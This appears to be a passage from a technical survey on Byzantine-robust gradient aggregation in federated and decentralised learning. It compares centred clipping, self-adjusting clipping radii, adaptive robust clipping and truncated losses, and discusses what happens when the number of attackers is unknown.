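2. Shorten every offset longer than τ to length τ, without changing its direction.
3. Average all n offsets and add the result to v.

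As a formula, this is

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server can stop there or use the new v as the reference point for another pass. By default it makes one pass per round, starting from the previous round's output. That output is a good starting point if honest vectors change little between rounds. Worker momentum helps because each honest worker then sends a running average of its gradients, which changes slowly.

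In the earlier example, four honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 and an attacker sends −54. If the previous output was 0.8, their offsets from it are −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and −54.8. With τ = 0.5, the server shortens 0.7 to 0.5 and −54.8 to −0.5. The average offset is then 0.02, so the new output is 0.82, about as close to the honest mean of 1.0 as the trimmed mean's 0.83.

The radius also limits how far the server can move in one pass. If the reference point were 0, every offset would be longer than 0.5, and the first pass would reach only 0.3. Further passes would give 0.56, 0.72 and 0.79, and the output would eventually settle at 0.83.

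Centred clipping does not discard distant vectors, so every worker keeps some influence. An honest worker with rare data still pulls the result towards its own vector, though perhaps less strongly than it should. In the example where eleven honest workers send −1 and ten send +1, Krum and both medians return −1. Centred clipping with a reference point of 0 and any radius of at least 1 shortens nothing and returns the exact mean, which is about −0.05.

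### Why the best radius depends on the spread

The clipping radius has to balance two errors. A small radius distorts the average of the honest offsets by shortening many of them, while a large one lets attackers shift the result further. The proof in *Learning from History* bounds both errors, and a simplified version shows how they determine the best radius.

Let D² be the expected squared distance from an honest vector to the reference point. Clipping leaves an honest vector at distance r unchanged if r is at most τ. Otherwise, it moves the vector by r − τ, which is less than r and, because r is greater than τ, less than r²/τ. Clipping therefore shifts the honest vectors by at most D²/τ on average.

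Each attacker can contribute an offset of length τ at most, and the server divides the sum of the offsets by n. Together the attackers can therefore pull the output by at most fτ/n = δτ. (Because the attackers' offsets count in the average, there is also an error of δ times the distance from the reference point to the honest mean. This is small if the reference point is good.)

The two bounds are equal when D²/τ = δτ, which gives

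τ = D/√δ

Each error is then at most √δ · D, so its square is at most δD². If the reference point lies within about ρ of the honest mean, D is also of order ρ, and the total squared error is of order δρ², as the definition requires.

The table shows both bounds when the attackers' share is 0.1. The shift from clipping cannot exceed D, so D caps the first two entries in the second column.

| Radius τ | Shift from clipping, D = 10 | Shift from clipping, D = 1 | Attackers' pull |
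|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 31.6 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 10 |

The best radius is 31.6 when D is 10 and 3.16 when D is 1. If D falls from 10 to 1 and the server keeps the radius at 31.6, it gains almost nothing from the closer agreement, because the attackers can still pull the output by 3.2. The square of that pull is 10, a hundred times what a radius of 3.16 would allow.

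The best radius also depends on δ, the attackers' share. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.025 doubles the best radius, because fewer attackers do less damage and the server can clip fewer honest vectors. With no attackers, the best radius is infinite and the rule becomes the plain average.

The radius in the full proof has the same form. Up to a constant, its square is (1 − δ)(ρ² + B²/3)/δ, where B bounds the typical distance from the reference point to the honest vectors' expected value. To set the radius, the server therefore has to know the attackers' share δ, the spread ρ and the bound B. It also has to update the radius on each pass as the reference point improves.

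### The 2021 guarantee

With such a radius and an attackers' share of at most 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l passes

expected aggregation error ≤ 3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · (starting error) + 4000 · δρ²

The starting error is the expected squared distance from the first reference point to the honest mean. Its effect fades quickly when attackers are rare. Reducing the factor (9.7δ)ˡ to one hundredth takes two passes when the attackers' share δ is 0.01, seven when it is 0.05 and about 150 when it is 0.1.

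The other term does not fade, so the constant c in the definition is 4000. This guarantee is very loose. With a share of 0.1, it allows an error of 400ρ², while the vector of one honest worker picked at random has an expected error of about ρ²/2. For the same share and 100 workers, the trimmed mean has a proven constant of 4.2.

Most of the 4,000 comes from the method of proof. The last pass needs a reference point that is independent of the vectors it clips, so the proof splits the workers at random, using two thirds to search for a reference point and the remaining third for the last pass. The search ends with a squared error of up to 154ρ², which the last pass multiplies by 24δ, and this accounts for about 3,700 of the 4,000. The search is also why the attackers' share is limited to 0.1.

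A server that already has a good reference point does not need the search. If that point lies within ρ of the honest vectors' expected value, the same proof shows that a single pass brings the expected squared distance to at most 30δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and they believe similar guarantees hold without splitting the workers.

A more recent result for a closely related rule suggests that the true constant is much smaller. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, analyse a version that drops offsets longer than the radius instead of shortening them. They prove an error of at most 10δD² for any minority of attackers. But their radius is again D/√δ, so setting it still requires a rough estimate of how far honest vectors lie from the reference point.

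### An error that survives perfect agreement

Centred clipping therefore satisfies the 2021 definition of a robust aggregator, which lets the server use ρ, but not the 2022 definition, which doesn't. In the bucketing paper, the rule's inventors conclude that it is "not agnostic" because the server must supply τ, and the right τ depends on ρ². They leave a self-adjusting radius as an open question.

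A counterexample by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, shows that a large preset radius can violate the bound, however large the constant. Suppose 20 honest workers all send 0, five attackers send 5, the radius is 10 and the reference point is 0. No offset is longer than 10, so the server shortens nothing and outputs the plain average, 25/25 = 1.

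Repeating the procedure leaves the output at 1. On the next pass the reference point is 1, so the honest offsets are −1 and the attackers' offsets are 4. Their sum is 20 × (−1) + 5 × 4 = 0, so neither this pass nor any later one changes the output.

The honest workers agree perfectly in this example, so their spread is zero and the definition requires an error of zero, whatever the constant. Centred clipping has a squared error of 1, so it doesn't meet the definition. The trimmed mean, Krum and both medians return exactly 0.

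The same attack works for any preset radius τ. If attackers send τ/2, the output is δτ/2 away from the honest mean, so a smaller radius reduces the error but never removes it.

Unlike those rules, centred clipping with a preset radius τ does not scale with the vectors it receives. If honest vectors lie much farther than τ from the reference point, the server shortens almost all of their distances from it to τ. Repeated passes then move the reference point towards the geometric median, where equal pulls from all the vectors cancel. If the honest vectors lie well within τ of the reference point, the server averages them along with any false vectors that also lie within τ.

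### A reference point that attackers can predict

The default reference point, the server's last output, has also drawn criticism because attackers can compute it. Every worker receives the model's parameters at the start of each round, so an attacker can recover that output by dividing the change since the previous round by the step size. The attacker can then send a vector exactly τ away from it, in whichever direction does the most harm, and the server will accept the vector without clipping it.

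The bound on a single pass still holds when attackers have this knowledge, because their combined pull is at most δτ. The greater concern is that they can pull in the same direction round after round, since each output becomes the next reference point.

In the example with 20 honest workers at 0, suppose the five attackers send 1,000 instead of 5. The server shortens their offsets to 10, and the first output is 2. If each pass starts from the previous output, the next outputs are 2.4 and 2.48, and they settle at 2.5. The honest offsets grow as the reference point drifts, and at 2.5 the twenty honest offsets of −2.5 cancel the five false offsets of 10. The drift in this example stops at fτ/(n − f), which is only 25% more than the pull in a single pass.

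The drift is therefore limited here, but the limit is again proportional to τ and does not depend on the spread. A predictable reference point is most harmful when the radius is too large.

Reusing the last output also complicates the proof, which requires the reference point to be independent of the current honest vectors. This assumption is reasonable if workers send gradients from new random batches. But with worker momentum, the last output and the current vectors both contain the same past gradients, so they are not independent.

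### A rule of thumb for the radius

In their experiments for the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues set the radius to

τ = 10/(1 − β)

Here β is the momentum coefficient, the weight each worker gives to its past gradients. The radius is 10 without momentum (β = 0) and 100 with the common choice of β = 0.9.

The formula accounts for how PyTorch, the software library they used, computes a running average. A true running average multiplies the old value by β and the new gradient by 1 − β. PyTorch also multiplies the old value by β but adds the new gradient in full. If the gradient stays the same from round to round, PyTorch's result grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient's length, or ten times for β = 0.9. The formula enlarges the radius by the same factor, so it is equivalent to using a constant radius of 10 with a true running average.

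The same paper compares this linear scaling with two alternatives, which the table shows for β = 0.9.

| Scaling | Radius for PyTorch's version | Equivalent radius for a running average |
|---|---|---|
| None: 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Square root: 10/√(1 − β) | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| Linear: 10/(1 − β) | 100 | 10 |

Linear scaling usually worked better than the square root, and training without scaling converged more slowly. This makes sense when workers have different data. Momentum does not reduce that heterogeneity, so a running average needs a radius that does not shrink much as β rises. Linear scaling still failed at β = 0.99 when attackers trained on falsified labels. According to the authors, this is because the vectors can become very large at that setting and heterogeneity dominates.

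In their earlier paper, *Learning from History*, where all workers draw on the same data, they instead left the radius for PyTorch's version unscaled. With β = 0.9, that makes the radius ten times smaller than linear scaling would. They argued that the radius should be proportional to the variance of the workers' vectors, although in their proof the square of the radius grows with ρ². The two papers give different advice for the same algorithm, so a practitioner would have to test which suits the data.

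Neither choice adapts to how closely the honest workers agree during training. The formula contains only β, which the server normally fixes in advance, so the radius stays the same throughout training. If five of 25 workers are attackers and the radius is equivalent to 10, the attackers can shift the output by 2 in every round, which is enough to reverse the server's step once the honest workers' mean is shorter than 2.

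Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and found that its final accuracy was stable. But the attacks in their tests mostly used vectors about as long as the honest ones, so a radius of 1,000 probably shortened nothing and left the server computing the plain average. If so, the result is better evidence that those attacks were mild than that any radius is safe.

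The bucketing paper nevertheless recommends centred clipping in practice because it performed so well in the paper's experiments. When a proper radius is hard to find, the paper suggests the geometric median with bucketing and worker momentum instead.

### What a preset radius makes possible

With v fixed and the radius τ preset, the server can clip each worker's offset without using the other workers' vectors. It needs only one distance per worker, whereas Krum compares every pair of workers and a median needs all the vectors together.

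This property suits secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the workers' vectors but not the individual vectors. The server can announce v and τ in advance, and each worker can clip its own offset, so the server needs only the sum. Karimireddy and colleagues list this compatibility among the rule's advantages, provided that one pass is enough. But an attacker would not clip its offset voluntarily, so the system also needs a way to check the length of a vector it cannot see.

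Separate processing also suits asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives instead of waiting for the slowest worker. In Otsuka and colleagues' asynchronous method, which uses centred clipping, each worker's first gradient in a round can move the combined result by at most τ/n. If the worker sends more before the round ends, the server gives each one exponentially less weight, so a fast attacker cannot flood the model with updates.

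Their theory sets the radius from the length of honest gradients instead of their spread. If every honest gradient has length at most G and the reference point is within G of zero, then every honest gradient lies within 2G of the reference point, so clipping at radius 2G never changes one. But with G = 10 and 20% of workers attacking, the attackers can shift the combined result by up to 0.2 × 20 = 4, even if all honest workers send the same vector.

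Otsuka and colleagues also state that vectors cannot be processed separately without what they call side information, such as a reference point and a radius. More precisely, no robust aggregator can apply one fixed function to each vector and then average the results. To see why, suppose all honest workers send the same vector x. The server must then output x whatever an attacker sends. Since the attacker can send any vector, the function must give the same result for every vector. The server's output would then be the same for every x, so it would be correct for only one.

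The argument still works if the function depends on a reference point and radius that the server fixed before the round. Those settings may suit the expected honest vectors, but they cannot make the rule exact for every vector on which honest workers might agree. Therefore, no rule that processes vectors separately in this way can be agnostic. To adapt to the current spread, the server has to wait for several workers' vectors and compare them before setting how much to clip any of them.

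## How can a clipping radius set itself?

The server can set the radius using the vectors it has just received. It ranks the workers by how far their vectors are from its current estimate of the honest mean, then uses the distance at a certain rank as the radius. The radius therefore shrinks as the honest workers come to agree. Gaucher and colleagues built such a rule in 2026, answering the question the bucketing paper had left open. Their rule needs an upper bound on the number of attackers but does not need to know the spread.

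### A radius from the ranking of distances

The rule is centred clipping with two changes. Before each pass, the server sets the radius τ to the 2f-th largest distance from its current estimate y to the n vectors. It then divides the sum of the n clipped offsets by n − f instead of n. The first pass can start from any point, and each later pass starts from the previous pass's estimate.

Gaucher and colleagues call the rule a Huber estimator, after the statistician Peter Huber. His 1964 loss function grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. Each pass of centred clipping is a gradient descent step on the sum of these losses.

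In the earlier example, 20 honest workers send 0, five attackers send 5, and a preset radius of 10 leaves the estimate at 1 forever. Suppose the new rule starts from the same estimate. The attackers' vectors are 4 away and the honest ones 1 away, so the tenth largest distance is 1 and τ = 1. After clipping, each honest offset is −1 and each attacker's offset is +1. Their sum is −15, and dividing by 20 gives a step of −0.75, which takes the estimate to 0.25. On the next pass τ is 0.25 and the estimate falls to 0.0625. Each further pass divides the estimate by four.

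The attackers cannot prevent this by sending different vectors. At most five vectors can be farther away than the honest ones, so the tenth largest distance is always the honest workers' distance.

If the server used the f-th largest distance instead, the attackers could choose the radius. In the example, the fifth largest distance is 4, so the five false offsets of 4 would cancel the twenty honest offsets of −1, and the estimate would stay at 1.

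### The proof

Let x̄ be the honest mean. If the server could add up only the honest offsets, at full length, dividing by n − f would take it exactly to x̄. Two things push it off course. It cuts the part beyond τ from the long honest offsets, and it adds up to f false offsets of length at most τ. The triangle inequality gives

‖new y − x̄‖ ≤ (1/(n − f)) · (total length cut from honest offsets + fτ)

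At most f of the 2f farthest vectors come from attackers, so at least f are honest. Each of these honest vectors lies at some distance r of at least τ, and the server shortens it by r − τ, leaving τ. The remaining lengths add up to at least fτ, which is at least as much as the attackers can add. The bracket is therefore no larger than the sum of the full distances r of the honest vectors among the 2f farthest.

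That sum has at most 2f terms, and the square of a sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares. The squared error is thus at most 2f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from the honest vectors to y. This average splits into the old squared error and V, the honest vectors' average squared distance to their own mean:

new squared error ≤ q · (old squared error + V), where q = 2f/(n − f)

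If 3f is less than n, q is less than 1. The starting error then fades by a factor of q with every pass, while the contributions of V add up to at most q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q). In the limit the rule has a robustness coefficient of

κ = 2f/(n − 3f)

The server never needs to know V, which appears only in the analysis.

With ten attackers among 100 workers, q is 0.22, and ten passes reduce the starting error's contribution more than a millionfold. Some of it remains after any finite number of passes, but the definition requires zero error when honest workers agree perfectly. A server can meet this requirement by starting from the coordinate-wise median, whose error is proportional to the spread. Three passes then lower the proven coefficient from the median's 5.06 to 0.34, close to the limit of 0.29.

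### How close this comes to the best possible rule

The table compares the proven coefficients for 100 workers with the smallest that any rule could have, f/(n − 2f).

| Attackers | Self-adjusting clipping | Trimmed mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 0.75 |
| 40 | – | 36 | 2 |

When attackers are rare, the self-adjusting rule is within a factor of about two of the lower bound. Its coefficient is below 1 whenever n is greater than 5f. A coefficient below 1 is a sensible minimum requirement, because using the vector of one honest worker picked at random would give an expected squared error of exactly V. Gaucher and colleagues say the trimmed mean needs n to be greater than about 25f to meet this requirement, but by the formula given earlier for its coefficient, about 9f is enough.

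Under the original definition, the constant c is 1/(1 − 3δ), which is 1.43 when the attackers' share δ is 0.1. The 2021 proof for centred clipping gave a constant of 4,000. Since c stays bounded as attackers become rarer, the rule is an agnostic robust aggregator without bucketing or mixing.

The rule's guarantee holds only when fewer than a third of the workers are attackers, whereas the trimmed mean's holds for any minority. This is a weakness of the rule, not just of the proof. Suppose 60 honest workers agree and 40 attackers send back the server's own estimate. The 80th largest distance is then zero, so the radius is zero and the estimate never moves.

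### Clipping lengths before another rule

Ranking can also set a limit on gradient length. Many implementations instead shorten long gradients to a preset length C before they apply a robust rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that this breaks the rule's guarantee, whatever C is. If all honest workers send the same vector of length 2C, their spread is zero, so the guarantee requires zero error. But the server halves each of their vectors, and the robust rule outputs half the right answer.

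Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sorts the vectors by length and computes

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The server shortens the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest, then passes all n vectors to a rule such as the trimmed mean. With three attackers among 15 workers, k is 4.8 rounded down to 4, so the fifth largest length becomes the limit.

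Since k is always smaller than n − f, at least one honest vector keeps its length. If the honest vectors are identical, none of them changes, and the failure above cannot occur. If they differ, clipping moves their mean, but the squared shift is at most V times the ratio of shortened to unshortened honest vectors. This ratio cannot exceed 2f/(n − 2f), and the theorem says that a rule with coefficient κ keeps a coefficient of at most

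κ + 2f/(n − 2f)

Because κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, the new coefficient is at most 3κ. The theorem therefore bounds the harm clipping can do but doesn't show that clipping helps. For the trimmed mean with ten attackers among 100 workers, the proven coefficient rises from 0.84 to 1.09.

Adaptive robust clipping measures each vector from zero rather than from an estimated centre, so it limits a false gradient's length but not its direction. In the first example, with honest values of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, it shortens the attacker's −54 to −1.5. The average of the five values is then 0.5, half the honest mean, so the server still needs the trimmed mean, which gives 0.83. Clipping around a good estimate also limits direction, because a vector on the wrong side of zero is far from the estimate even if it is short. However, adaptive robust clipping has no reference point for an attacker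 to predict, and it needs only one sort per round.

Since k is at least f, the limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest vector, which the paper describes as an important property. The paper also states that the combined rule's output cannot exceed that length. This is true for Krum and the geometric median, but not always for coordinate-wise rules. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1), which is longer than all three.

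### What adaptive robust clipping gained in training

Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers with the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. For each of five attacks, they recorded the best accuracy reached at any point in the run, then reported the lowest of the five. This slightly overstates every method's accuracy, since a real server would not know at which round to stop.

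In tests on handwritten digits with 15 workers, no single preset clipping limit always worked well. A limit of 2 was best when workers' data differed strongly, but a limit of 20 was much better in the most extreme split. The limit of 2 did well with three attackers, but its accuracy fell below 50% with four. Adaptive robust clipping matched or beat the best preset limit in every setting, without tuning.

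The gain over no clipping was larger when the workers' data differed more. With ten honest workers and one attacker, clipping made little difference when the data were moderately mixed. With a more uneven split, it raised accuracy from below 65% to almost 98%, and in the most extreme split from about 15% to more than 85%. The gain also grew with the number of attackers. On moderately mixed data, clipping made little difference with up to three attackers, but with seven it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

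The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, show the same pattern. One of 17 workers was an attacker.

| Rule after mixing | Data split | No clipping | Adaptive clipping | No attacker, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | uneven | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Geometric median | uneven | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Trimmed mean | very uneven | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Geometric median | very uneven | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

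These gains are large for a step that slightly worsens the guarantee. The proposed explanation is that worst-case theory allows for any starting model, while real training starts from well-chosen parameters where gradients are short. If no false gradient can be longer than the longest honest one, an attacker cannot easily drive the model out of this favourable region. The final error can then provably fall below the lower bound that holds for arbitrary starting points.

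The theorem applies only when the number of attackers is just below the largest that any method could tolerate. In a system of fewer than 640 workers, at most one number of attackers meets this condition, so the theorem can explain little of what happened with 11 to 17 workers.

An experiment that multiplied the usual starting parameters by factors from 1 to 5 supports the explanation more directly. In the most extreme data split, clipping gained about 70 percentage points at a factor of 1 and nothing at 5. But training at a factor of 5 also failed without any attacker, so clipping had little to protect there.

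### Dropping distant vectors

Clipping shortens a distant attacker's offset but still counts it, so the attacker keeps some influence. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that this biases the result even when the server starts from the exact honest mean. Their loss function grows with the square of the distance up to τ and is constant beyond it, so on each pass the server ignores every vector farther than τ from its estimate, adds up the remaining offsets and divides the sum by n.

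Suppose eight honest workers send −1, eight send +1 and four attackers send 1,000. The honest mean is 0. With the radius from the paper's theorem, centred clipping moves to 0.58, while the truncated rule ignores the attackers and stays at 0. Gaucher and colleagues' self-adjusting rule settles at 0.33.

The bias is less damning than it looks. By the paper's own formula, its square is at most δ/(1 − 2δ) times V, which equals the lower bound f/(n − 2f) for every rule. The truncated rule avoids this error on this particular set, but attackers who stay just inside the radius count in full. Accordingly, the paper proves the same coefficient for both rules:

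κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This is finite for any minority of attackers. At a share of 0.1 it equals 1.0, compared with 0.29 for the self-adjusting rule.

The theorem's radius depends on V and on the distance D from the estimate to the honest mean:

τ² = (1 − δ)/δ · (D² + V)

The server has neither the honest mean nor V, so Wang and colleagues estimate both from the vectors it has received. They estimate the honest mean with the coordinate-wise median. To estimate V, the server computes the median absolute deviation of each parameter, which is the median distance of the workers' values from their median, then squares it and sums over all parameters. The resulting rule needs δ as an input but not the spread. In tests on handwritten digits, it did about as well as a version given the true radius.

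The estimate can be poor when honest workers fall into two groups. In the example above, the four attackers move the median from the middle to +1. Eight honest values then lie at a distance of 2 from it, so the median absolute deviation is 2 and the estimated radius at the honest mean is 4.5 instead of 2. If the attackers send 4.4, their values are not clipped and move the output to 0.88. The self-adjusting rule still gives 0.33, which is the farthest false values can move it when it starts from 0.

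The experiments are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits when seven of the 20 workers are attackers. The Huber rule tested is an older one that needs a tuned setting, not the self-adjusting rule.

| Attack | Truncated rule | Huber rule | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | 95.4% | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 96.5% | 81.5% | 57.8% |
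| Label flipping | 96.8% | 86.9% | 92.9% |
| Small shifts hidden in the noise | 91.5% | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| Mimic | 94.1% | 96.0% | 92.1% |

The truncated rule's worst result is far better than the other two rules' worst results. It does slightly worse than the Huber rule on the last two attacks, whose false vectors lie among the honest ones. The choice of attacks also helped it, because a rule that discards distant vectors works best against long ones. Wang and colleagues made the vectors in the inner-product attack several times longer than the honest mean, while the usual test makes them a tenth of that mean's length. On CIFAR-10 with four attackers among 25 workers, the truncated rule's lowest accuracy was 68%, against 53% for the geometric median, the next best rule.

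### Training without a server

Self-adjusting radii appeared earlier in decentralised training, where machines, or nodes, exchange models with their neighbours in a network instead of using a server. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) had each node clip its neighbours' models around its own. A node can trust its own model, so it always has an honest reference point.

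Their theorem assumes "an appropriate choice of clipping radius", but that radius depends only on the distances to honest neighbours, so a node would have to know which neighbours are honest to compute it. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises this as a serious problem because the method is very sensitive to the radius.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) replaced the earlier clipping radius with one that any node can compute. If at most b of a node's neighbours are attackers and all connections count equally, the node sets its radius to the 2b-th largest distance between its own model and its neighbours' models. Their later rule for a server uses the same ranking.

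In a fully connected network with h honest nodes and f attackers, one exchange reduces the honest models' average squared distance from their original mean to at most 4f/h of its previous value, or 40% with 40 honest nodes and four attackers. This guarantee requires fewer than a fifth of the nodes to be attackers, and no method can give a guarantee when a third or more are. A radius based only on the honest nodes' distances would extend the guarantee to that limit, so the gap between a fifth and a third comes from not knowing which nodes are honest. Ignoring the b farthest neighbours instead of shortening their offsets has a weaker guarantee, which requires fewer than a ninth of the nodes to be attackers.

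Repeated exchanges bring the honest models together, but each exchange lets the attackers shift the common mean a little, and these shifts accumulate. Such methods also need a highly connected network. If only a few connections link two groups of honest nodes, a few well-placed attackers can keep the groups' models apart. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) lists this need as a limitation.

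## Can a rule also do without the number of attackers?

A rule can work without the number of attackers, as the two medians do, but its error then no longer shrinks in proportion to the fraction of attackers. To get the full guarantee of an agnostic robust aggregator, the server has to supply an upper estimate of the number, and a high estimate reduces accuracy. Statisticians have found a way to avoid the estimate, but it requires knowing the spread.

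### Which rules need a count

The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median have no settings. The trimmed mean, Krum, nearest-neighbour mixing and self-adjusting clipping use the assumed number of attackers, f̂. Bucketing also needs f̂ if the server uses the theoretical group size.

Bucketing does not need the number of attackers if it always groups workers in pairs. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with centred clipping on 53 workers, and training still went well when almost a quarter were attackers. A quarter is the theoretical limit, because the attackers could then contaminate half of the pairs. But pairing only halves the spread, however few attackers there are, so even with no attackers, the median of the pairs' averages can differ from the honest mean.

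### Assuming too few attackers

Underestimating the number of attackers can remove all protection. Suppose 22 honest workers send 0, three attackers send 1,000, and the server uses a trimmed mean that allows for two attackers. The server drops two values of 1,000 and two zeros, and the remaining 21 values average 47.6. The error should be zero because the honest workers agree exactly, but the attackers can make it as large as they like by sending larger numbers.

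Ziyi Chen, Su Zhang and Heng Huang use this argument in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* to prove that a rule built for f̂ attackers may have no finite robustness coefficient κ against more than f̂. They also construct a training run that diverges. Every honest worker has the same loss, w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, but the attackers drive w towards infinity by sending slightly larger values each round. Both proofs use the trimmed mean. The medians don't fail in this way because they don't take the number of attackers as an input.

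### Assuming too many attackers

An overestimate is safer. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule with coefficient κ against f̂ attackers has at most the same coefficient against any smaller number. But there is a limit to how much the coefficient can improve when fewer attackers are present. If the true number is f, every such rule has

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

They also prove that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum, so the formula is correct up to a constant factor for the best possible rule. The table shows the minimum for 25 workers.

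| Assumed number f̂ | Smallest possible κ with two attackers | Smallest possible κ with none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

The proof adapts the earlier argument with zeros and ones. Suppose 15 workers send 0 and ten send 1. A rule built to withstand ten attackers must output 0, because all ten ones could come from attackers, and the honest workers would then agree exactly. But if there are no attackers, the honest mean is 0.4. The squared error is then 0.16 and the average squared distance to the mean is 0.24, so κ must be at least 0.16/0.24 = 0.67. If two of the workers that sent 0 are attackers, the honest mean is 10/23 and the same calculation gives 0.77.

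A rule built for two attackers does not have to allow for the possibility that ten workers are attackers. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean of these values is 0.38, which is close to the honest mean in either case.

When there are really two attackers, assuming ten therefore raises the smallest possible κ about eightfold. This factor doesn't depend on how much the honest workers' gradients differ, so the error still goes to zero as their spread does.

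The last row of the table applies to the medians. With 25 workers, they withstand up to twelve attackers, so they cannot beat the minimum for f̂ = 12. A rule that isn't given the number of attackers is therefore subject to the same minimum as one that assumes the largest possible number.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied this loss of accuracy when there are no attackers. Chen and colleagues cite coefficients from that work of f̂/(n − f̂) for the trimmed mean and, with 25 workers, 12/13 for the coordinate-wise median. Both equal the minimum, so no rule that withstands as many attackers could have a smaller worst-case error when there are none.

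A median can still be the better choice for a server that knows the number of attackers only roughly. With two attackers among 25 workers, the geometric median has a proven coefficient of 4.8. The trimmed mean's proven coefficient is 0.63 if the server assumes two attackers but 36 if it assumes ten. The 36 is probably far too high, given that the exact value without attackers is 0.67, but nobody appears to have proved a much lower one for this case.

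### What a wrong guess costs in training

Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean, varying the assumed number of attackers from zero to seven. The table shows some of the accuracies, compared with 10% for random guessing.

| Assumed number | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, well-mixed data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, well-mixed data |
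|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

On well-mixed data, assuming one attacker too few lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while assuming three too many lowered it by less than two, so a server with such data should guess high. But on very uneven data, allowing for two attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by more than 12 points, because the trimmed mean dropped values that carried information about rare kinds of images.

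The attackers in this test sent random vectors, which is a crude attack. These vectors were long enough to ruin training when the server dropped too few values, but a subtler attack might change how much overestimating the number of attackers hurts training.

### Why the definition lets the rule know δ

A rule that withstands even one attacker needs the attackers' share δ as an input to satisfy the original definition. Suppose 24 workers send 0 and one sends 1. The definition requires the rule to output the average, 0.04, if there are no attackers, and 0 if the worker sending 1 is an attacker. Without δ, the rule has the same input in both cases, so it cannot give both outputs.

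Watching the workers for more rounds may not help, because an attacker can imitate an honest worker with unusual data in every round. Chen and colleagues use this to extend their lower bound to whole training runs. In their example, some workers' data favour a parameter of −1 and the others' favour 0. With 25 workers, ten in the first group and no attackers, the best compromise is −0.4. A rule built for ten attackers instead settles at 0, the value favoured by the other fifteen workers' data.

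### Knowing the spread instead of the count

The title of a paper by Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, seems to contradict this. They study how to estimate a quantity such as a mean when an unknown share of the samples is false. Their method takes any estimator that needs an upper bound on that share and removes the need for it:

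1. Run the estimator several times, each time with a different assumed share.
2. Draw a ball around each result, with a radius equal to the error that the estimator guarantees at that share.
3. Choose the smallest share whose ball overlaps the balls of all larger shares, and output its result.

Suppose the estimator guarantees an error of at most ρ√δ̂ whenever the assumed share δ̂ is at least the true one, and the server knows that ρ is 10. It gets these results:

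| Assumed share | Result | Guaranteed error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 6 | −5 to 7 |
| 0.16 | 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 2 | 10 to 14 |

If the true share were at most 0.04, all three ranges would contain the true value and therefore overlap. The last range doesn't overlap the others, so 0.04 is too low. The server chooses 0.16 and outputs 4.

A share that is too low can pass the test by luck. The true share always passes, because its ball and the balls for all larger shares contain the true value. The chosen share is therefore no larger than the true one, and their two balls overlap. By the triangle inequality, the output's distance from the true value is at most three times the bound guaranteed for the true share (nine times for squared error). A variant that outputs a point common to all the overlapping balls reduces the factor from three to two, and Jain and colleagues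 prove that no method can do better with the same information.

The method takes little compute. If each assumed share is the previous one divided by 1.1, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Statisticians call this idea Lepski's method, and *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) had already used it, with the same threefold increase in error.

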